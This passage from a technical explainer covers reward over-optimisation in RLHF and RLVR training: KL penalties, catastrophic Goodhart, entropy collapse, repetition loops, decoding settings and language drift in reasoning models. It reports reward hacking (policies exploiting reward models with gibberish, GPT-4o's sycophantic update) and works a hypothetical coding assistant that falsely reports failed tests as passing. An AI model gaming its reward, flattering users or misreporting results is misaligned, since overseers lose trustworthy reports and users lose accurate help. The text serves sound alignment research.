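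In one set of experiments, researchers varied the KL penalty. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL but did not change the gold reward at any given KL, so it acted like early stopping. It did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

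Replacing the proxy during training should postpone the decline. Suppose developers split training into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh data at each one. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the stages' distances add up to $d$, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of $b\,d \ln k$. Gao's team expected this prediction to fail for large $k$ and did not test it.

These results come from 2022 and cover only GPT-3 models and one family of prompts, so the coefficients don't apply directly to current systems. The gold model also only approximates human judgment, so any mistake it shares with the proxy counts as quality in the experiment.

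### A test with human preference data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They trained policies against the first model and graded them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the second model giving lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. As the team acknowledge, two models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so the test probably misses some over-optimisation.

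Bai's team also found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL. If the policy changes by a small amount $\delta$, the reward changes in proportion to $\delta$, because the starting policy was never optimised for that reward and so is not already at a maximum. KL is at its minimum when the two policies are identical, so it grows in proportion to $\delta^2$. Reward therefore grows with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and doubling the gain takes four times the KL. The team took this linear relationship as a sign that most RLHF training stays in this region of small changes, where it may mainly make the model do more often what it could already do.

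Their KL coefficient was only 0.001 and KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. On their reward model's scale, a difference of 0.1 shifts the predicted preference between two responses from 50/50 to 52.5/47.5. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### What later studies confirm and change

Output quality also rises and then falls as KL grows in experiments outside Gao's set-up. Human raters gave lower scores to summaries from over-optimised policies, and the same pattern appears in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

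The square-root relation now has a partial proof. Bai's team had guessed that their straight line might be an upper limit on the reward available at each KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves such a limit for a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. In that model, a policy with a KL of $K$ nats can raise the average gold reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is two standard deviations at 2 nats.

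The same paper supplies the law for data that Gao's team could not find. With $M$ preference comparisons, the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

Once the KL divergence from the base model, $K$, exceeds roughly $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further movement. The usable KL therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling it requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000.

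The study tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for $M$ itself. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that experiment alone doesn't show which of the two logarithmic forms is right, but the tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. However, the study used only best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, both limited to 8,192 samples per prompt, and did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning reaches much larger KL values, where it may well behave differently.

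Some researchers have recently questioned whether KL is the right quantity to limit. Huang and co-workers (2025), cited in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), argue that a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent over-optimisation and propose a penalty based on chi-squared divergence. That measure averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so it penalises making a rare response common far more heavily. The most extreme case against KL came from an earlier study of rare but enormous reward errors.

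### When rare errors defeat the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, $U = V + X$. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

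If the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, while their true quality is no better than the reference model's. This has been called "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Such a policy leaves almost all responses alone but raises the share of responses whose error exceeds a large threshold $t$ to $c/t$. These responses add at least about $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the average proxy reward. In this example, $c = 10$ and the reference model produces an error above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, which is a heavy tail. For comparison, the last column gives the KL for a light tail, where that probability is $e^{-t}$.

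| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it, after the change | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

In every row, the proxy reward rises by at least about 10. With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve this gain with almost no KL by making its errors rarer and larger. With the light tail, the KL required stays at about 10 nats. Changing $\beta$ does not help in the heavy-tailed case, because the reward can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks to zero.

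Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case, would show the change. The Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 nats in the table's second row to 13.8 in the third, while KL falls. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. The paper's experiments support this result, but the researchers created the heavy tails themselves, either by building them into the rewards or by attacking the reward model with chosen tokens.

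The limited evidence on ordinary reward models is reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. A policy that wrote the best one they found in 1% of its responses would move more than 13 nats from the base model and gain only about 0.02 in reward. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and results from two open models may not apply to every reward that developers use now.

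A model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed. In practice, the theorem matters only if the largest errors are enormous. It doesn't apply to rewards between 0 and 1, which most right-or-wrong checks use, because the limit from Pinsker's inequality in the previous section forces the gain towards zero as the KL shrinks to zero. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa's team think actual training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL.

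They also prove that if error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ towards zero raises true quality without limit. Kwa's team suggest that Gao's curves fall despite this result because error and quality are not independent, and whatever makes the proxy overrate a response also tends to make the response worse. In one of their examples, errors occur only among responses of middling quality. The highest proxy scores then go to middling responses with large errors, so selecting harder for the proxy brings quality back to average even though error and quality are both light-tailed.

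### Fluency or purpose

Alignment researchers disagree about how much protection a KL limit provides. Some think it keeps sentences close to ordinary text but does little to control what they are used for, so a policy can exploit its reward in long, well-written paragraphs. Others think that because KL covers whole responses, the limit also discourages strategies that the reference model would rarely follow.

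KL measures how improbable a change is under the reference model, and a change of purpose can depend on very few words. Suppose a coding assistant's tests have failed, and the reference model would falsely report success in 5% of such cases. A policy that always reports success, but otherwise writes the report as the reference model would, has a KL of $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, on these prompts. A policy that always writes the same twenty tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of one in ten thousand under the reference model, has a KL of 184 nats. A limit of 10 nats on each prompt would stop the gibberish but allow the false report, which may do more harm.

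A long and unusual plan requires more KL. Always following a plan of ten choices, each with a probability of 5% under the base model, takes 30 nats. This supports the broader view, but only while the choices stay improbable. The silent teacher's empty replies, for example, soon became likely. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a KL limit relative to a model that merely predicts human behaviour will become unreliable for more advanced agents, though they concede that present systems are too weak to fail exactly as described in their theory.

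Over-optimised text can also be fluent. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues had policies that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure. Their KL coefficient was too small for this to test a strict limit. The silent teacher is a small test of one, and it favours the narrow view. A tight KL limit can stop a policy from writing long stretches of text to which the reference model assigns very low probability, but it gives much weaker protection against a bad strategy that the reference model already follows occasionally.

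### Safety and helpfulness after further training

Quality can also fall as KL grows when nobody is optimising a flawed reward. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) first used reinforcement learning to make four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model safer. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. They varied the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-5}$, trained for one or two passes over the data, and either updated the whole network or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

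The safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as the per-token KL from the safety-trained model grew, but they fell less in larger models. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model. Most of the settings stayed below that level, so the team used 0.3 as the main KL budget for their other experiments.

This is forgetting rather than over-optimisation. Training on the mathematics data weakened behaviour that the models had learned earlier, even though the data did not reward unsafe or unhelpful answers. The measurements do not prove that KL itself causes the damage, because high KL came from aggressive training, which may harm a model in other ways.

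Sabbaghi's team also estimate how much reward a policy can lose if later training moves it by an average of $\rho$ nats per response. For small shifts, the largest loss is about $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward across the model's responses. The upper limit on gains, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, has the same form, so a given small amount of KL can lower the reward by as much as it can raise it, depending on the direction in which training moves the model.

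The formula suggests that a model will lose less performance if it is first trained so that its responses earn consistent rewards. The team's method does this by giving extra weight to low-scoring responses. When the team trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them on code, those trained with its method kept 22% higher accuracy on the MATH benchmark than those trained with the standard algorithm, GRPO.

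### Why no threshold in nats is universal

Training is not always safe up to 0.3 nats per token. Cohen's teacher policy already produced clearly worse conversations with a KL budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens, or about 0.04 nats per token.

No single KL limit, whether per token or per response, suits responses of every length, since 0.3 nats per token is 30 nats over 100 tokens but 1,200 over 4,000. Neither measure reliably tracks output quality, because a short passage can determine what the rest of a response does, and harmless changes of wording can also increase KL. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy during training increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while some very small, well-aimed changes alter its behaviour substantially. They therefore advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods.

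The amount of KL that is safe also depends on the reward used as a proxy for quality. A larger reward model or more preference data changes the KL at which quality peaks, even when the policy, task and algorithm stay the same. The same KL can also be too high for one goal and too low for another. Bai et al. found that one of their models was over-optimised for harmlessness, with scores at the upper edge of those in the reward model's training data, while it probably still had room to improve in helpfulness.

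Prompts also differ in how the proxy reward is distributed across responses, which an average KL limit does not take into account. Hsu and colleagues estimate the shape of the reward's upper tail separately for each prompt, and select responses more cautiously where many score near the maximum. Across tests in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference, this did better than applying one fixed strategy to every prompt.

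The effect of model size is less settled. In Sabbaghi's experiments, larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness at the same KL, whereas Gao's two policies peaked at nearly the same KL. The two studies measured different kinds of failure, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but neither gives a rule for converting a KL limit from one model to another.

A KL threshold can still be useful in the set-up where it was measured. With the method and the reward model fixed, Gao's curves were regular enough to predict results at higher KL from results at lower KL. A developer who has found the KL at which quality peaks for one combination of model, reward and task can use it to decide when to stop similar runs, but has to measure it again after changing the reward model or training algorithm.

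## Repetition, nonsense and stock phrases

The mildest symptoms of over-optimisation look like bad writing habits. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert describes early chat models that used stock phrases such as "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model", hedged, apologised constantly, and gave repetitive answers that told the user nothing. His most extreme example is a reply that only repeats the word "Javascript".

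Padding is the easiest of these habits to trace to a reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. To test their reward model, they asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. Policies trained on such rewards wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the largest policy's advantage over SFT.

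Lambert describes two models from April 2025 that were tuned too far toward what users liked. Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 and second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. That score came from an experimental variant tuned for those voters, which wrote long, gushing answers full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower. In the same month, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users told it. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards. The update did well on benchmarks and A/B tests, although expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI withdrew it after three days.

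Irritating habits can have causes other than too much optimisation. In 2023, Llama 2 Chat answered a question about how to kill a Linux process by refusing to help harm a living being. Many users blamed "too much RLHF", but Lambert thinks the developers' data guidelines and the system prompt also contributed.

Fluent and accurate output can also be wrong for the task. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to write summaries, but the policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The team suspect that labellers favoured copied sentences because these were quick to check.

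Fluent reasoning that ends in an absurd answer is more serious. Repeated words, mixed languages, special characters and random text are worse still. A run may not go through these stages in order, because they have different causes.

### When raters turned against the summaries

Stiennon's team also measured how far a policy could drift before people disliked its summaries. They trained a range of PPO policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL coefficient so that some policies drifted much further than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

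Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be ones the labellers liked less.

One of these policies had moved 250 nats from the SFT model. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so this is more than 5.2 nats per token. The SFT model must therefore have given the policy's tokens a geometric mean probability below 1 in 180. Text this improbable can hardly be ordinary prose, which contains many tokens that are easy to predict from the words before them.

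Quality also declined when the reward was not a neural network. Stiennon's team used best-of-$n$ to optimise ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the policies improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the SFT models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained with human feedback.

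### A sign error, and the two halves of the KL penalty

A bug in Ziegler's project produced a policy that wrote fluent but low-quality text. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations that people would rate worst. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished.

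Literally reversing both terms of $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards drift and would not keep text fluent. The outcome fits $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ instead. Presumably the first reversal flipped the whole objective, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's sign. The best policy under this objective is the reference model tilted towards the text that people like least. If one in a thousand of the reference model's continuations were explicit, writing only explicit text would require a KL of $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats, well within the team's 10-nat target for happy text. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reference model would write, whether the reward is good or terrible.

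Another of Ziegler's experiments shows which part of the penalty keeps text readable. From the definition of reverse KL,

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards text that is probable under the reference model. The team removed the penalty and trained a policy to continue stories, rewarding it with a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. The policy continued three unrelated story openings with the same line, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The team then added back only an entropy bonus. The continuations now varied between samples but were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". In both versions, the classifier's average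 probability that the text was positive was 99.97%.

The entropy term prevented identical answers but did not keep the text grammatical, which depends on the term that compares the text with the reference model. The comparison term would not be enough alone either, because without a reward for variety the best policy would again be a single response for each prompt.

### High scores for unfamiliar text

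Ziegler's classifier had learned from real reviews, in which words like "love" and "easily" presumably appear in sentences of praise. This gave it no basis for scoring a string of such words that didn't form a sentence, so its scores for such text were unreliable. The policy moved towards text that the classifier scored too highly.

This mechanism produces whatever the reward model overrates, which may be ungrammatical praise, rare tokens, special characters, or a particular subject. An OpenAI policy trained too hard for positive sentiment reportedly steered every story to a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

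In the training curves, the proxy reward and KL rise together, and the reward often reaches scores that no ordinary text receives. Entropy is a poor indicator of degraded text, because the output was gibberish both when entropy was almost zero and when it was at the target set by Ziegler's entropy bonus. That target was 30 nats over a 24-token continuation, or 1.25 nats per token, which is about the uncertainty of an even choice among three or four tokens.

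### Entropy collapse

Entropy collapses when one continuation takes nearly all the probability. To see how an update does this, consider a single position in the text. The network gives each possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. A small change $\Delta z_i$ in the logits changes each probability by $p_i(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z})$, where the bar marks the average weighted by $p$. Putting this into $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ gives

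$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{p}\left(\log p_i,\ \Delta z_i\right).$$

Entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, and rises when it raises the logits of unlikely ones. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats. Adding 1 to the likely token's logit cuts the entropy to 0.17 nats. Adding 1 to the unlikely token's logit instead raises it to 0.54 nats.

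Likely tokens appear in most of the responses that a policy samples, so they receive most of the credit when those responses score well, and each update makes them even more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that researchers have seen the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue, story writing, video captioning and code generation.

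Korbak gives an example in a blog post on the same work, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. The reward was 1 if a text contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. A single mention in a sensible sentence would have earned the full reward, but the model ended up writing "Paris" as often as it could. A simplified case shows why. If each position in a 50-token text has a 1% chance of being "Paris", the text has a 39% chance of earning the reward. Raising the chance to 10% at every position increases this to 99.5%. The model can therefore succeed by making the word more likely everywhere, without learning where it belongs, and nothing in the reward discourages extra mentions.

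*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) contains an even clearer example. One sample opens with a few disconnected words, including "inspires" and "classic", and then repeats "charm" and a comma dozens of times.

In milder cases, the text stays readable, but repeated responses to a prompt all begin the same way and are nearly identical overall. Entropy falls towards zero while the reward levels off. Learning then slows because a policy that always produces the same response never produces a better one.

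Readers of Korbak's post disagreed about whether low entropy is a fault in itself. One argued that a model should often converge to zero entropy because the best answer to a question is not random, and that developers who want variety should include it in the reward. Another expected people to remain unable to give reliable feedback on difficult matters such as truth, and therefore wanted models to stay close to existing data. The first argument is fair when a policy has settled on a correct answer, but it doesn't justify a policy that keeps producing the word "charm".

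A model can also lose variety without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, became known for repeatedly giving much the same answers. OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, rather than using RLHF as some observers had suspected. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the loss of variety was greater in this model than in RLHF models, some of which had higher entropy than their base models. These models date from the GPT-3 era, and longer or harder reinforcement learning may have different effects.

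### Loops that feed on themselves

Repetition can also build up within a single response. Language models continue patterns in their context, as the silent teacher's empty replies showed, so each repeated phrase makes the next repetition more likely. If a loop has a 90% chance of continuing after each repetition, it lasts 10 repetitions on average. At 99% it lasts 100, and at 99.9% it lasts 1,000. A modest change in the model's probabilities can therefore turn a short loop into pages of the same sentence. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% takes only 0.07 nats of KL per repetition. As with the empty replies, later repetitions add little KL because the reference model also assigns a high probability to continuing the pattern.

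A looping response typically starts well, then repeats a word, a sentence or a whole step of reasoning until it reaches the length limit. In the training curves, average length jumps and more responses end at the limit. Average entropy also falls, which can be misleading because a few long loops can lower it while most responses stay the same. Suppose one response in ten loops for 4,000 tokens, while the other nine are normal and have 400 tokens each. The loop then makes up more than half of all tokens. If normal text has an entropy of 0.5 nats per token and the loop has almost none, the average over all tokens drops to 0.24.

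Zhao's student model showed both symptoms when it trained with reverse KL on its own long responses. Those two curves could come from a policy that has become rigid everywhere or from one that gets stuck in a loop late in its answers. Plotting entropy by position in the response would distinguish the two, because a rigid policy has low entropy from the first token, while a loop lowers entropy only after it starts.

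### Entropy explosion

Updates can also push entropy up until the next token is close to random. By the covariance formula, this happens when training keeps raising the probability of unlikely tokens relative to likely ones. This helps where the model's usual choice was wrong. But noisy rewards or overly large updates can also raise unlikely tokens where the usual choice was right, and the model then loses the regularities that make its text readable.

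The maximum entropy depends on the size of the vocabulary. For GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, it is $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats per token. Text becomes unreadable at much lower entropy. If each token has a 1% chance of being random, a 500-token response contains at least one random token 99% of the time, and the model generates everything after it from a context that includes the error. Sentences start well, then pick up stray word fragments, foreign characters and symbols, and eventually the text has no grammar at all.

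This random text doesn't favour particular words, unlike Ziegler's gibberish, which kept repeating the same few happy words. It also scores poorly on a reward that checks for a correct answer, so that reward falls as entropy rises, whereas reward rises when a policy exploits a reward model.

KL also rises steeply. Suppose a policy spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary, and the reference model gives those tokens a probability of one in a hundred million, again as a geometric mean. The KL is then $18.4 - 10.8 = 7.6$ nats per token. Responses may hit the length limit here too, but this time because the token that ends a response is as rare as any other. At a chance of 1 in 50,257 per position, only about 8% of responses would end within 4,000 tokens.

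### Repetition and nonsense from decoding settings

A model that has not been over-trained can produce the same symptoms if the software that picks its tokens has the wrong settings. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. *Beam search* keeps several candidate texts at once and looks for the most probable one overall. Stiennon and his co-workers note that beam search often improves quality but can also lead to repetition, citing *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), by Ari Holtzman and colleagues. Part of the problem is that beam search aims for the most probable text, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley observe that a language model's single most likely output is often poor.

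Temperature is a milder version of the same choice. Software divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities, so values below 1 favour likely tokens and a value of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Take a loop that has an 80% chance of continuing at $T = 1$, with one alternative. It lasts 5 turns on average. At $T = 0.5$, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 94\%,$$

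and the loop lasts 17 turns. With greedy decoding, the same loop never ends, although the model's weights are the same in all three cases.

Greedy decoding is not always harmful. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for all their final comparisons because it gave better summaries than higher temperatures. Their summaries were under 48 tokens, which leaves little room for a loop to develop.

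High temperatures produce the opposite fault. If the right next token has a probability of 90% and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 10% equally, setting $T = 2$ lowers the right token's probability to 1.3%. A sound model would then write random text that looks just like the result of an entropy explosion.

To tell whether repetition comes from the sampling settings or from training, a developer can first run the base model on the same prompts with the same settings. If it repeats itself as much as the trained model does, the settings are probably the cause. The developer can then sample from the trained model at a temperature of 1, with no filter that removes unlikely tokens. Repetition that persists there, but not in the base model, comes from training. This comparison can mislead because developers sometimes build a temperature into the model itself. Before reinforcement learning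 began, Ziegler and colleagues divided their initial model's logits by 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the task, so their policies at a nominal temperature of 1 started from a sharper distribution than plain GPT-2's.

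## Language switching and unreadable reasoning

Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a problem, before they give an answer. In RLVR, a program usually checks only the answer. Let $z$ stand for the chain of thought and $y$ for the answer, and let the correct answer $y^*$ earn a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. The average reward on a prompt $x$ is then

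$$\pi(y^* \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y^* \mid x, z).$$

The sum includes every possible chain of thought, and the reward depends only on the total. A model that solves problems in clear English gets the same reward as one that solves them in a mixture of English, Chinese and its own abbreviations, if both are right equally often.

Training still changes the wording, because the algorithm credits every token in a correct response, whether or not the token helped. GRPO samples a group of responses and credits each with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 responses out of 16 are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. An odd word that appears in one of the 4 correct responses and 3 of the 12 wrong ones gets a total credit of zero. If by chance it appears in 3 correct responses and 3 wrong ones, the total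 is about 3.5, and the word becomes more likely. These chance effects average out over many batches, but if several in a row favor the word, nothing in the reward brings it back to its old frequency.

A KL penalty does pull the policy toward the reference model's way of writing, because the optimal policy under the penalty produces correct responses in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model writes 1% of its correct solutions partly in Chinese, so does the optimal policy. In practice, how well this works depends on the size of the penalty and whether the reference model stays fixed.

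### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language reward

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to see how far reinforcement learning could take a base model without supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team rewarded only correct answers and the use of tags separating the reasoning from the answer. They put no limits on the reasoning itself because they suspected that human reasoning patterns might restrict exploration. They also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, having found that policies exploit them in large-scale training. This removed one source of over-optimised text, but it also meant that the reward did not depend on how the reasoning was worded.

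Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer and were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model's training on text in many languages, especially those two.

R1-Zero's training included a KL penalty, but the coefficient was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. After the first 400 steps, the penalty therefore measured drift from the latest reference model rather than from the base model. If the policy had moved 5 nats in each of the 26 intervals, the measured KL would never have exceeded 5 nats, regardless of the total drift from the base model.

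For R1, the team first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}$$

The training code added this score to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, writing a tenth of the words in another language lowers the total reward by 0.1, so it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The score depends only on which language each word belongs to, so a string of unrelated English words would get full marks.

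DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The share of words in the target language fell steadily during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same in both runs, and accuracy in coding was slightly lower with the reward. The team accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning. One comparison on a small model can't establish how the reward affected the full-sized R1's accuracy, but it gives no sign that consistent language requires a large loss of accuracy.

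The reward did not eliminate language mixing. A press summary from Nature Asia lists it among R1's remaining limitations, and notes that the model is optimised only for Chinese and English. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second stage of reinforcement learning because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

### Whether mixing helps

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that, on the MATH500 benchmark, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts. The paper interprets this difference as a sign that English is the model's preferred language for reasoning. Longer chains of thought also contained slightly more switches per token, and the paper interprets this as a strategy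 for difficult problems.

The correlation between language switching and output length is only weak evidence that the model switches as a strategy. On a hard problem, a model may need more tokens and also drift from the prompt's language, without the switch helping it solve the problem. Some switches clearly don't contribute to the mathematics, such as when the model ends a Chinese solution with the English words "Final answer".

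*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) tested the effect of language mixing more directly. Conditioning answers on reasoning with denser switching did not significantly change accuracy. Performance tended to be better when the switches were more accurate, but worse when they were more fluent. These results suggest that the amount of mixing is largely a by-product, although particular switches may help, and that reasoning that reads smoothly isn't necessarily better.

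Text that mixes languages is also arguably still readable. Bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence too, and a reader who knows both languages can follow them. Reasoning is harder to read when the words belong to one language but no longer carry their usual meanings.

### A definition of language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, have tried to explain when this kind of change occurs. They set aside repeated tokens and other text that exploits a faulty reward model, and study new but internally coherent ways of writing. They define a model's *language drift* as its distance from human language instead of from its base model:

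$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^{(HL)}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of prompts, chains of thought and answers that people would write. Nobody can calculate it, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as unknown but fixed.

The language drift in the theorems is a forward KL, so it penalizes lost variety much more than new gibberish and doesn't measure how hard the text is to read. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while a model that always gives the same clear, correct explanation has infinite drift.

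### What the three theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller model an RLVR run as a series of checkpoints whose average reward never falls. Their first theorem states that such a series can drift without limit:

$$\sup\,\mathrm{LD}\big(\pi_n^{(RL)}\big) = \infty$$

The proof blends the starting model with a policy that always writes the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write, then gives the best answer to the prompt. As the starting model's share shrinks, both the reward and the drift rise. At a share of one in a thousand, the drift has grown by about $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats. The proof would also work with a textbook solution in place of the strange chain of thought, because any policy that approaches a single response drifts without limit under this definition.

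The theorem describes what the reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller are clear that permission is not a cause. It also assumes no KL penalty. With a fixed reference model and a reward between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum never lowers the probability of a response by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi^*) \le \mathrm{LD}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can drift at most 10 nats further from human language than the reference model is. At DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats, which barely constrains the policy.

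The second theorem concerns SFT. If the model's cross-entropy on the data distribution never rises during training, its language drift stays below some finite number $\gamma$:

$$\sup\,\mathrm{LD}\big(\pi_n^{(SFT)}\big) \le \gamma < \infty$$

SFT scores the whole response, including the chain of thought, so a model that stopped assigning probability to the reasoning in the data would have a higher loss.

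A finite limit can still be too high to matter. The proof's value for $\gamma$ grows with the largest ratio between a response's probability in human writing and its probability in the training data. If people write some response with a probability of $10^{-20}$ and the data distribution gives it $10^{-30}$, then $\gamma$ is at least about 10 billion nats. The assumption about cross-entropy also excludes overfitting, where the model gets better on its training examples but worse on the distribution they came from. If the examples contain unreadable reasoning, SFT will teach the model to imitate it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

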